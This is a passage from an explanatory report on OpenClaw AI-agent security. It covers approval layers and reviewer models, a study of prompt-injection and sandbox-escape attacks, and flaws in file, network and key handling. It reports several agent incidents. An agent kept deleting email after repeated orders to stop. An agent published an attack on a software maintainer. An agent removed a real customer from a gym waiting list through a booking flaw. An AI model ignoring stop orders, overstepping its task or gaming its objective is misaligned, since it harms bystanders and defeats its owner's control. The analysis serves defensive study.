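Another response is to have a second model review commands before the owner sees them. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes how the framework's auto mode does this. Commands on the allowlist run immediately. For any other command, OpenClaw sends the reviewing model the command, its inputs, the folder, the machine, the names of any environment settings and the parser's analysis. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command to run once, but cannot add it to the allowlist. If the command is risky or ambiguous, or the reviewer takes too long, OpenClaw prompts the owner.

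The owner can choose a stronger model for reviews than for the agent's ordinary work. OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat everything in the command, including file names, as untrusted, and passes the decision to the owner if the command contains text meant to influence the verdict.

The reviewer does not receive the owner's request or the email that led to the command. This makes it harder for a hostile email to mislead both models, but the reviewer can then judge only whether a command looks dangerous. OpenClaw's developers have written that the question users care about is "did I want this to happen?" Either the owner or an attacker could have asked for a command that copies a customer list to a shared folder, and its text may be the same in both cases. The developers are experimenting with approvals that take the current task into account.

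OpenClaw kept auto mode optional. Its developers said they wanted to protect people without taking choices away from them, but would consider making it the default for more users if it proved useful. Anthropic has made automatic review the default on its individual and team plans, according to its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

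### A test of an approval layer

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection an approval layer adds to what the model already provides. They wrote 47 attack scenarios, including disguised commands, files with hidden instructions and requests for administrator rights. They ran each one on OpenClaw with six models, with and without an approval layer they designed, which is separate from OpenClaw's exec approvals.

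The layer inspects every tool call. It lets familiar safe commands through. For the rest, it uses rules or a second model to look for disguised intent, compares the call with text patterns for known dangerous actions, and checks whether a risky tool would run outside the sandbox. It then combines the results into a risk level. In the test, the layer ran low-risk calls, required a person's approval for medium- and high-risk calls, and refused critical ones by default.

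| Model | Stopped without the layer | Stopped only with the layer | Total, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83%) | 4 | 43 (91%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68%) | 2 | 34 (72%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (49%) | 8 | 31 (66%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (28%) | 2 | 15 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23%) | 1 | 12 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17%) | 1 | 9 (19%) |

Without the layer, 156 attacks succeeded across the six models. The layer stopped 18 of them, about 12 per cent. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. The layer helped least with Gemini and DeepSeek, where owners needed it most, stopping only one more attack on each.

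The layer's weaknesses resemble those of OpenClaw's own filter. DeepSeek carried out all three attacks that used encoded text, with or without the layer. In another scenario, the user asked for a summary of a file containing hidden instructions to send system settings to an outside server. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed those instructions both with and without the layer. The layer also checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps.

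Shan and colleagues leave tests with human operators to future work. Their results show how often the layer noticed an attack, but not whether a tired owner would have refused it. They also did not measure how many prompts the layer would produce during ordinary work, which largely determines how tired the owner gets.

The totals may slightly overstate the layer's benefit. Shan and colleagues add the additional attacks stopped with the layer to those stopped without it, so an attack that a model happened to refuse in one run and carry out in the other still counts as stopped. They report that GPT's response to the hidden instructions varied between runs.

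The sandbox in this test was a designated folder, not a container, and attempts to escape it failed only 17 per cent of the time on average. Without the layer, the test logged access outside the folder but did not block it. Some of the targets were ordinary system files that a model has little reason to protect. The result is good evidence that models do not enforce folder boundaries by themselves, but it does not measure how well a Docker container prevents escapes.

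### Files and containers

Software has to enforce those boundaries, and OpenClaw's file code had often failed to do so. A path that seems to stay inside a permitted folder can lead out of it through a reference to the parent folder or through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Eight advisories in the February snapshot involved code that checked a path before following such links.

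OpenClaw's developers collected their safer file routines into a shared library called fs-safe. A program that uses the library specifies a folder, and fs-safe blocks writes outside it. OpenClaw, its plugins and related services can all use fs-safe, so plugin authors do not have to write their own checks.

The fs-safe library prevents mistakes in code that uses it, but its developers state that it is not a sandbox. A plugin that is allowed to run commands can still use them to change files elsewhere. A plugin author can also avoid the library, though OpenClaw intends to count that against a plugin's trust rating on ClawHub.

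Using fewer files also reduces the risk. OpenClaw planned to move conversations, schedules and plugin data from loose files into a database. Version 2.0 did this for sessions, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

None of this makes the agent's workspace, the folder where it normally works, a secure boundary. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October test of version 2026.9.3 with Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model running on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in security audit had warned that the sandbox was off. TechSpot lists restricting file access to the workspace among the improvements in version 2.0, but an agent that can run commands directly on the computer can bypass limits on its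 file tools.

The sandbox has also had flaws. OpenClaw used to pass a container's settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that only the owner could have written them. A malicious plugin, or an agent able to edit the configuration, could give the container access to the connection that controls Docker. A program inside could then start a new container with access to the whole computer. Another flaw let anyone who could reach the sandbox's remote desktop over the network use it without logging in.

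The repair to the container settings added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as a sign that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults rather than from OpenClaw. OpenClaw now refuses to share certain system folders, Docker's control connection, or any folder that contains them. This is again a list of forbidden items, so it blocks only what the developers thought of. The list, as Suwansathit and colleagues give it, does not include the owner's documents, which many owners will want to share with the agent anyway.

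### Checking a web address

An agent often fetches web addresses chosen by other people, such as those in emails, documents and search results. Such an address may lead to a device on the owner's network or, if the agent runs on a rented server, to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue access keys to programs on that machine. An outsider cannot reach these addresses directly but may be able to get the agent to fetch them, an attack called server-side request forgery.

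OpenClaw first tried checking each address before fetching it. Computers use DNS, the internet's directory of names, to translate a name such as example.com into a numeric address. OpenClaw did this once for the check and again for the fetch. An attacker who controlled a name could return a harmless public address for the check and an internal one for the fetch, so the agent would contact an address that OpenClaw had not checked.

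Seven advisories in the February snapshot involved a check that missed forbidden addresses written in a different numeric format, much as the command filter missed a shortened option.

OpenClaw's replacement, Proxyline, sends OpenClaw's web traffic through a proxy, a relay program that the owner has configured. The proxy checks each address as it opens the connection, rather than beforehand, and refuses forbidden ones. The owner can also use the proxy's records to see where the agent has connected. Proxyline only directs the traffic, so it offers no protection unless the proxy has suitable rules.

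The developers acknowledge that some traffic can bypass Proxyline, including low-level connections and traffic from separate programs that OpenClaw starts, such as a download command run by the agent. Rules that block internal addresses also do not stop the agent from sending private files to a public website. To prevent this, the owner needs a list of permitted destinations, ideally enforced outside the framework.

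### Stored keys

OpenClaw has usually kept its access tokens and other keys in ordinary files. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated this a critical threat because anyone who can read the files can take over the connected accounts. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* points out that every skill could read the same file of keys. NemoClaw also stored keys as plain text in June, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

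Both frameworks rely on file permissions, which prevent other user accounts on the computer from opening the file. These permissions do not stop programs that run under the owner's account, including the agent's own commands and any malware the owner has installed.

Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services, describes the key file as the main target of the ClawHavoc campaign. However, the Mac malware that Koi identified was a general password stealer, not one made for OpenClaw. A thief who has the keys can use the accounts from another computer, where none of OpenClaw's limits apply. Even if the owner deletes the malicious skill, the thief can keep using the accounts until the keys are replaced.

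OpenClaw has been replacing the keys in its configuration file with secret references, which point to where each key is stored. Once the keys are replaced, someone who copies only that file gets none of them. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* covers references to environment settings, separate files, OpenClaw's own store, and password managers such as 1Password and Bitwarden.

OpenClaw warned in May that an agent that can read files can still open an old configuration file with keys left in it. After switching to references, owners therefore have to delete the old copies, run an audit for leftover keys, and isolate any keys that references do not support.

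As of September, OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a further protection. If a task needs a new key, the agent can ask for it by name, and the owner types it into a masked field that bypasses the conversation. OpenClaw can then give the agent's commands a placeholder instead of the key. When a command contacts a website, a proxy on the same machine replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the owner has approved that key for that site. A malicious script that sent the placeholder to an unapproved site would not reveal the key.

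With the proxy in place, an approved site could still return the key in its reply, and an attacker who tampered with DNS could direct an approved site's name to another server. The proxy also does not cover commands in the sandbox or on other connected machines. Even when the proxy prevents a key from being stolen, a misled agent can misuse that key.

### The defaults in version 2.0

Version 2.0 left two disputed choices in place: the sandbox is still off by default, and OpenClaw's secret store is not encrypted on disk.

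OpenClaw justifies the sandbox setting by assuming that the agent serves one trusted person, a position it restated in September. Companies that want stricter limits have to configure them. A practical argument for this is that an assistant is much less useful if it cannot reach its owner's files or programs. But trusting the owner does not mean trusting the strangers whose email the agent reads, and the sandbox matters mainly when one of them has misled the agent.

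The release may also have made the sandbox setting easier to overlook. The developers removed some configuration steps and moved others out of the initial setup so that people could start their first conversation sooner. A new owner could therefore connect a mailbox before learning that the sandbox exists.

OpenClaw says that file permissions protect the store, as they do the other credentials in its database, and recommends an external tool such as 1Password or Vault for anyone who needs stronger isolation. Encryption would help if someone stole a backup or copied only the database. It would help less against malware on a running machine, because the gateway runs unattended and must be able to unlock the store itself. Auth0 argues that agents should receive limited, delegated access instead of the owner's keys, and that encryption is not the answer.

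Later releases do not appear to have changed either choice. The sandbox was off in the October test of version 2026.9.3, and that month OpenClaw still listed the placeholder proxy as off by default. By 25 November, the project's blog, *What we're building, fixing, and learning*, had announced no change to the sandbox default or to encryption, though it might not have covered a smaller change.

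## Harmful mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage even when every message it receives is genuine. It may misread or lose an instruction, it may pursue the owner's goal in ways the owner did not want, or the software it runs on may break. A more capable model may follow instructions better, but it can't fix software failures such as a gateway that doesn't start.

The cause of a mistake is not always clear. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, began using OpenClaw in late January to send himself a news digest at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. Either a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the connection to iMessage could have caused this.

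### An instruction lost in a full inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages anyway.

Willison reproduced Yue's account on 23 February, with her screenshot of the conversation. At six in the evening she asked the agent what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until all the old mail was gone. Yue could not stop the agent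 from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue blamed compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Every batch of emails uses up some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the framework has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, then replaces that part with the summary and keeps the most recent messages.

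Suppose a window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each email takes up 1,000. The window would be full after about 200 emails. The owner's request came before all of them, so it would be among the first things to be summarized.

A summary must be much shorter than the original, so the model writing it has to choose what to keep. The summary needs the goal, such as clearing out the inbox, and the progress so far, such as which messages look disposable. A condition like "wait for my approval" is only a few words near the beginning, and none of the hundreds of emails that follow refer to it. If the summary leaves out that condition, the agent has a list of messages to delete and no instruction to wait.

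Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox, which was never large enough to trigger compaction. This kind of fault can therefore go unnoticed in a careful trial and appear only when the owner connects a real account.

Her account is first-hand, and the screenshot supports what she wrote about the deletions and the ignored messages. The screenshot does not include the summary, so compaction is her own diagnosis, though a plausible one. Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were the newest messages. OpenClaw's gateway queues messages for the same conversation, so hers may have been waiting for the current round of work to end.

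An owner can protect a lasting rule from compaction by putting it in the agent's standing instructions, which the framework supplies separately from the conversation. The model may still fail to follow the rule. Exec approval and the scopes on a mail token don't depend on what remains in the context window, so they are safer ways to restrict deletion.

### Going further than the owner asked

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do. He told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and started screening candidates. Luo told the news agency AFP that he was looking for love but that the profile did not show who he really was (The Star, *Hot bots*, 2026).

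AFP quoted from the profile, so it almost certainly existed, but Luo is the only source for the wording of the instruction. He had not asked for a dating profile, though the phrase "other platforms" did not rule one out. A human assistant would probably have checked with him before creating one.

AFP found that one of the most popular profiles on the site used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account, which would make this ordinary impersonation rather than an agent's mistake.

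#### The attack on a software maintainer

Luo's agent embarrassed its owner, but an agent called MJ Rathbun harmed someone who had no part in running it. In February 2026 it proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison reported at the time.

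The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went online. The operator wrote in one sentence that they did tell the agent how to respond, but the context suggests that the word "not" is missing.

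OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent is allowed to edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when the agent was right, and another not to be an "asshole". The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added. The operator may have written a combative character from the start, or the agent may have made itself more combative by rewriting its own instructions.

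Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub activity. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It is therefore very unlikely that a person typed every step, but the operator could still have sent a single message during those hours and would have an obvious interest in denying it.

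The operator had sensibly run the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog to attack him. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared. When the operator heard about the negative reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

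#### The gym waiting list

In August, an Australian named Andrew told ABC News that his OpenClaw agent had broken the rules of his gym's booking system. He had asked it to take over booking his morning workouts. The agent bypassed the limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead.

Andrew then turned to the waiting list for a class, on which he was fourth. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked it to do so. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a place held it. It reported that it had "tested" this on the customer at the top of the list, and that Andrew was now third.

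The agent caused harm by testing the flaw on a real customer. A programmer would normally test such a flaw on a second account of their own. When Andrew asked the agent to put the customer back, it replied that it could not. The flaw let anyone remove other people but did not let the agent add them back.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) cites the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* did something similar when it wiped its own mail setup to get rid of one message.

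The evidence for the gym case is weaker than the official response might suggest. ASD based its notice on the ABC report and does not mention an investigation of its own. ABC published parts of Andrew's conversation with the agent, but he works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story. It is also unclear which model the agent used. Willison says it was Claude Opus 4.6, but Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified the exact model. Steinberger added that the same thing could have happened with other frameworks, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to behave this way. If the agent did run on Opus 4.6, its model was at least six months old.

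#### An unapproved post at Meta

In March 2026, an agent caused a serious incident at Meta by posting an answer on an internal forum without approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An engineer had used the agent, an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on the forum.

A second employee followed the agent's advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorized employees could access systems holding sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. The Verge described the advice as inaccurate in a report included in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public record of harm involving AI.

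Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. That confirmation and an internal report make the incident better documented than the gym case or the attack on Shambaugh. In these accounts, the agent posted a wrong answer, labelled as written by AI, and the exposure followed when a person acted on it, so "rogue", the word in several headlines, overstates what the agent did. The engineer could have caught the error by reading the answer first, but only if they knew the subject well enough.

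### The faulty releases of April 2026

An update that breaks the framework can make an assistant unreliable even when its owner gives clear instructions to a good model. This happened to many OpenClaw users in the last week of April 2026. The problems began around version 2026.4.24 and were obvious by version 2026.4.29. Gateways became slower, and some installations got stuck in a loop trying to repair missing components. Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and other channels also worked less well. Many users went back to an older version.

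OpenClaw explained the failures in a post titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week". The developers had been moving channels, model connections and other optional parts out of the core program and into separate plugins, partly for security. Each part of a program may rely on packages written by other people, which rely on further packages, and attackers had recently tampered with packages that many JavaScript programs use. A smaller core gives such an attack fewer ways in.

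The developers shipped these releases with the move only half finished. Some plugins still came with OpenClaw and others did not, and the program checked and repaired their components whenever it started or updated. The gateway therefore did far more work than necessary. A code change listed in the Openclaw Newsletter fixed a similar bug that reloaded the whole list of plugins each time the agent handled a message. Each reload took between 20 and 32 seconds.

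OpenClaw's post describes lost time but no lost data or wrong actions. An outage can still harm someone who relies on the agent. An agent that watches for messages from a school can't alert the user to one while its gateway is down. A crash partway through a task can also leave accounts inconsistent, with the project review on Thursday in the calendar but still on its old date in the task tracker. If the gateway fails after sending an email but before recording that it was sent, the agent may send it again when it restarts.

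Going back to an older version could also bring back security flaws. OpenClaw had fixed the four Claw Chain flaws in version 2026.4.22, shortly before the trouble began. Owners who returned to 2026.4.23 kept those fixes, but anyone who went back to a version before 2026.4.22 lost them, about two weeks before Cyera published details of the flaws.

The project made its first changes within days. Version 2026.5.3 made installing, updating and removing official plugins more robust and reduced the gateway's work at startup, according to OpenClaw's release notes. Steinberger admitted that too much of the release and support work had depended on him, and said the OpenClaw Foundation and OpenAI were helping to build a team. He promised a long-term-support release alongside the faster ones.

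Later versions deal more directly with failed updates. According to OpenClaw, since version 2026.9.1 the updater stops if it detects a known problem that would prevent a restart, and it offers a clearer way to restore a working installation if an update still fails. If a plugin installation fails, the framework undoes the changes so that the owner can try again. Running tasks keep using the old version of a plugin, and later tasks use the new one only after it has loaded successfully.

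### How often agents make such mistakes

News reports can't establish an error rate, because they rarely cover tasks that agents complete correctly. The control runs in the memory experiments by Wang, Tu and colleagues give a rough measure for the models of early 2026. Even with no false information planted in their memory, agents took harmful actions without asking first in 10 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

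The researchers chose requests that could easily lead to harm, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. The results also do not show how often the models of late 2026 delete or send something by mistake. Steinberger's remark that newer models usually refuse to exploit flaws is encouraging, but he gave no figures, and a model that refuses to break into a booking system may still forget a condition its owner set.

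The same team's checklist prevented nearly all of these mistakes on Sonnet 4.5, so the model could apparently recognise most of the risks when made to look for them.

Even a low error rate adds up in an account that the agent uses all day. An agent that handles 100 emails a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make about 36 mistakes a year. Whether the owner can accept that depends on which tasks go wrong. Putting a newsletter in the wrong folder does no harm, but replying to the wrong client might lose the owner a contract.

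### Drafts, undo and narrower access

The simplest protection is to give the agent only the permissions its task needs. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so a mail token with read-only scope would have been enough, and the mail service would have refused every deletion regardless of what the agent remembered. Read-only access is less convenient because the agent cannot archive newsletters or label messages. An owner can start with it and add scopes once the agent's suggestions have been good for a while, though Yue's experience suggests running that trial on the real inbox.

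For email and public posts, the agent can write a draft and let a person send it. A draft step at Meta would have given the engineer a chance to stop the forum post. This step works best when software enforces it, because compaction can remove an instruction to write only drafts. The Gmail scope that lets a program create drafts also lets it send them, so the framework or mail tool has to block sending.

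A draft step also helps only if someone reads the drafts. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to respond without asking, and would presumably have switched off a draft step. People who approve dozens of good drafts will start to skim them, as they do with exec approvals, so it makes sense to keep the step for messages to outsiders and let the agent send routine internal notes without review.

Undo takes less of the owner's attention because they need it only after a mistake. How much it can repair varies widely, even among the actions in the earlier morning email example.

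| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Archive or relabel an email | Move it back | Nothing, once the owner notices |
| Move an email to the trash | Restore it before the provider empties the trash, after 30 days in Gmail | Nothing, if the owner notices in time |
| Delete an email permanently | Usually impossible | The message is gone |
| Send an email | Usually impossible | The recipient has read it |
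| Move a meeting | Move it back | Guests have had a notice and may have changed their plans |
| Change a task's due date | Change it back, if someone knows the old date | Colleagues may have worked to the wrong date |

An owner can make an agent much safer by letting it trash messages but not permanently delete them. Gmail's scopes support this distinction. The comments in Yue's screenshot refer to trashing mail, so she may have been able to recover it. Undoing an agent's changes also requires a record of what it changed and what was there before. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute because it may leave out the action that went wrong.

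A limit on bulk actions keeps a mistake small enough to repair by hand. The limit has to apply to the agent's total actions over a period, not just to each command. One command in Yue's screenshot asked for only 20 messages, but the agent planned to repeat the process until no old messages were left. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have halted it after the first batch. A similar cap on outgoing messages would have spared Boyd and his wife most of the 500 they received, regardless of what caused the agent to send them.

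The owner also needs a way to stop the agent without messaging it. Revoking the agent's access at the mail provider cuts it off from the mailbox even if it never reads another message from the owner. The owner can do this from a phone, which would have been quicker than running to the Mac mini.

These measures protect the owner's accounts better than they protect other people. The gym customer lost a place because somebody else's agent sent a request that the booking system should have refused, and no setting in Andrew's mailbox or calendar could have restored that place. ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly where other companies' services or other users are involved. In the waiting-list case, approval would have helped only if it had been required before the agent's first test.

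## Why fixing these problems takes time

OpenClaw's maintainers have to sort through many invalid reports before they can fix real security flaws. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories on GitHub, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. The other 28 were presumably still waiting for a decision.

Reports labelled critical were the least reliable. The maintainers published 14 of the 109 and closed the other 95, or 87 per cent. They closed 54 per cent of the 1,200 reports with lower severity labels.

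### How the maintainers sort reports

Maintainers have to triage reports, deciding which describe a real problem and which of those to fix first. For each plausible report, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, find its cause, write and test a fix, release it and publish a notice. Steinberger wrote that dropping everything for an advisory five times a year was annoying, but fifteen a day "breaks the process".

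The project wrote SECURITY.md to close bad reports faster. It sets out the trust model and lists behaviour the maintainers expect. They can point to it when someone reports that an agent runs commands, an installed plugin runs code, or a person who already has the gateway token can use it to do harm.

Researchers benefit from filing vulnerability reports because a published advisory credits the person who found the flaw, and they can show a CVE number to employers and customers. Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". AISLE, a company whose AI system searches software for vulnerabilities, counted the credits on 73 published OpenClaw advisories and announced that it had become the leading source. Its reports were valid, since the maintainers had published them, but the announcement shows that a company can use a high count to attract attention. Writing or reviewing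 a fix brings much less attention.

Language models have also made convincing vulnerability reports easy to write, but checking them still takes maintainers' time. In January, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports. According to Steinberger, they had received too many that sounded technical but contained nothing an attacker could use.

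*Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, a post on a personal blog, describes how one person filed eight OpenClaw issues on 19 March, each rated 9.0 or higher out of 10 and submitted with a proposed fix. Three of the bugs appeared only when an owner combined certain settings, so a maintainer who tested them on a standard installation could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The figures for invalid reports rest on the judgement of the maintainers, who have an interest in a low count of real flaws. GitHub keeps closed, unpublished reports private, so outsiders can't review the 746. A study by researchers at York University in Canada, who had no such interest, offers a partial check. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 public issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's repository and found that only 180 described a concrete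 security concern. But public issues differ from private advisories, and a concrete concern isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker can use.

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a scanner run by Anthropic. That is 56 per cent, almost the same as OpenClaw's overall rate of 57 per cent, though curl's sample is very small.

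Critics have mostly disputed the maintainers' broader claims of progress, rather than whether particular flaws were fixed. flyingpenguin's security blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* counts 433 published CVE records in OpenClaw's first five months and argues that AI agents are producing quick patches for a design they can't repair. The count doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than less famous software, because far fewer people search that software for flaws. The design objection is stronger because many of the flaws did share a few causes.

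Steinberger says the number of new advisories fell significantly as the project hardened its code. Hardening probably contributed, but SECURITY.md also lists which reports the maintainers will reject, which may have kept researchers from submitting some. The dispute over *Agents of Chaos* was about the same question of whether harm that results from a shared agent's ordinary powers counts as a failure of OpenClaw.

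### One mistake in many places

A valid report usually describes one instance of a mistake that developers have also made elsewhere. The display-name flaw recurred because each channel adapter checked senders separately. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report*, which uses data from before 18 March, counts more than 60 ways to bypass allowlists across more than 20 messaging services. It attributes them to the same cause as the display-name flaw: checks that rely on details people can change.

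Adapters also differed in checks unrelated to identity. Owners could limit the size of incoming pictures and other media, but until OpenClaw version 2026.2.22, several channels loaded a remote file into memory before applying the limit. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-32049* (2026), a stranger could therefore slow or crash OpenClaw by sending a very large file. Fixing this in one channel would not have protected the others.

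The same problem exists between layers of the framework. An allowlist, an approval step and a sandbox each control whether a request may go ahead, and AISLE calls such checks "different implementations of the same question". After a developer corrects one, the others may still treat the same request differently. The attack that led from one tool call to control of the computer combined flaws that the maintainers had rated separately. Triage by severity works badly for such attacks because no single report describes the full danger.

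The same kind of error can also appear in another part of the code soon after a fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes a function that checked whether a file was inside the sandbox and then read it in a separate step. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.31. About three weeks later, it fixed the same kind of error in the code for OpenShell. That second error was part of Claw Chain.

In June, a related mismatch affected OpenClaw's command approvals. The gateway and a connected machine could use different environment settings, which are values that influence how a program runs. According to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, a caller with limited rights could exploit the difference to do more than the approval covered. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.6.5.

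Some fixes also remove something owners rely on. Deleting the unsafe comparison of Telegram usernames was the easier part, but the developers also had to write and test the tool that converts owners' existing allowlists.

Developers can keep old settings working, but that leaves more code to secure. The release notes for *openclaw 2026.2.14* list new names for the settings that control private messages on Slack and Discord. The old names still work, and the repair tool can convert them. Until every owner has switched to the new names, OpenClaw has to treat both forms the same way, and a future security fix has to cover both.

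Steinberger acknowledges that ordinary users have lost some features because of hardening. Most of the hardening addresses threats to installations that several people share, and someone running one agent on a laptop may never face those threats. Companies were by then using OpenClaw for real work, so the team accepted some faults in single-user setups that had worked well.

### The Trail of Bits audit

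An outside audit in the summer of 2026 found the same kinds of mistake as part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help open-source projects find and fix flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review AI-generated findings before maintainers receive them, then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects.

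ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports that the auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search the code and that people at Trail of Bits reviewed what it found. The reviewers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical. OpenClaw shipped the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

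The 24 vulnerabilities came from 27 private advisories. Even if the other three were mistaken, the share of wasted reports was far smaller than the maintainers faced in spring. A maintainer of another project, quoted by Trail of Bits, said the programme's reports were better than any others received that year. Trail of Bits chose the quotation, but the small number of unconfirmed findings at OpenClaw also suggests that the programme's reports were good.

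ClawBeat lists several causes that recurred:

- **Permissions got lost between steps.** An agent may pass part of a job to another agent or tool. If the limits on the original request don't travel with it, the second step can run with more rights than the person who made the request.
- **One thing had several internal names.** A rule that applies to a tool or session under one name may fail to match it under another.
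- **OpenClaw checked one thing and acted on another.** The sandbox file errors belong to this group.
- **Old permissions outlived a change.** If OpenClaw checks access only when a long task begins, a person whose access the owner has since withdrawn can keep using the agent until the task ends.

Permission changes during a task matter more for agents than for most software, because an agent may work for hours on one request. The framework can check permissions again during the task, but then every part of it that can act has to use the updated permissions.

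ClawHub had a similar flaw, which became public days after the audit. According to stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw*, the marketplace recorded who first published an organisation's skill and relied on that record before checking the person's current rights. A former member could transfer or delete the skill, and so take over a name that users trusted.

It is encouraging that these auditors reported no critical findings, since they had access to the code, strong models and the maintainers' help. But OpenClaw changes quickly, so the code they examined was soon out of date. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports more than 80,000 commits (recorded code changes) by 26 August, or about 290 a day since the project began.

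### What users and developers report

The audit covers flaws in the code, but many problems come from how people set up OpenClaw. The York study covers both. Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums. They used two language models to find 1,218 posts that might concern security, then reviewed these by hand and kept 162. They added the 180 GitHub issues, of which 137 were closed and 43 were open at the time of collection.

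They then matched each report to one or more types of software weakness in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list. They found 521 instances of 59 types and sorted them into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open gateway, or an agent with more rights than it needs |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files visible to the wrong people |
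| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that the agent or program treats as an instruction |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | An unsafe skill, plugin or software package |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords or keys without proper protection |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service open to the internet, or an agent that can reach internal addresses |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop that uses up money or computing power |
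| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

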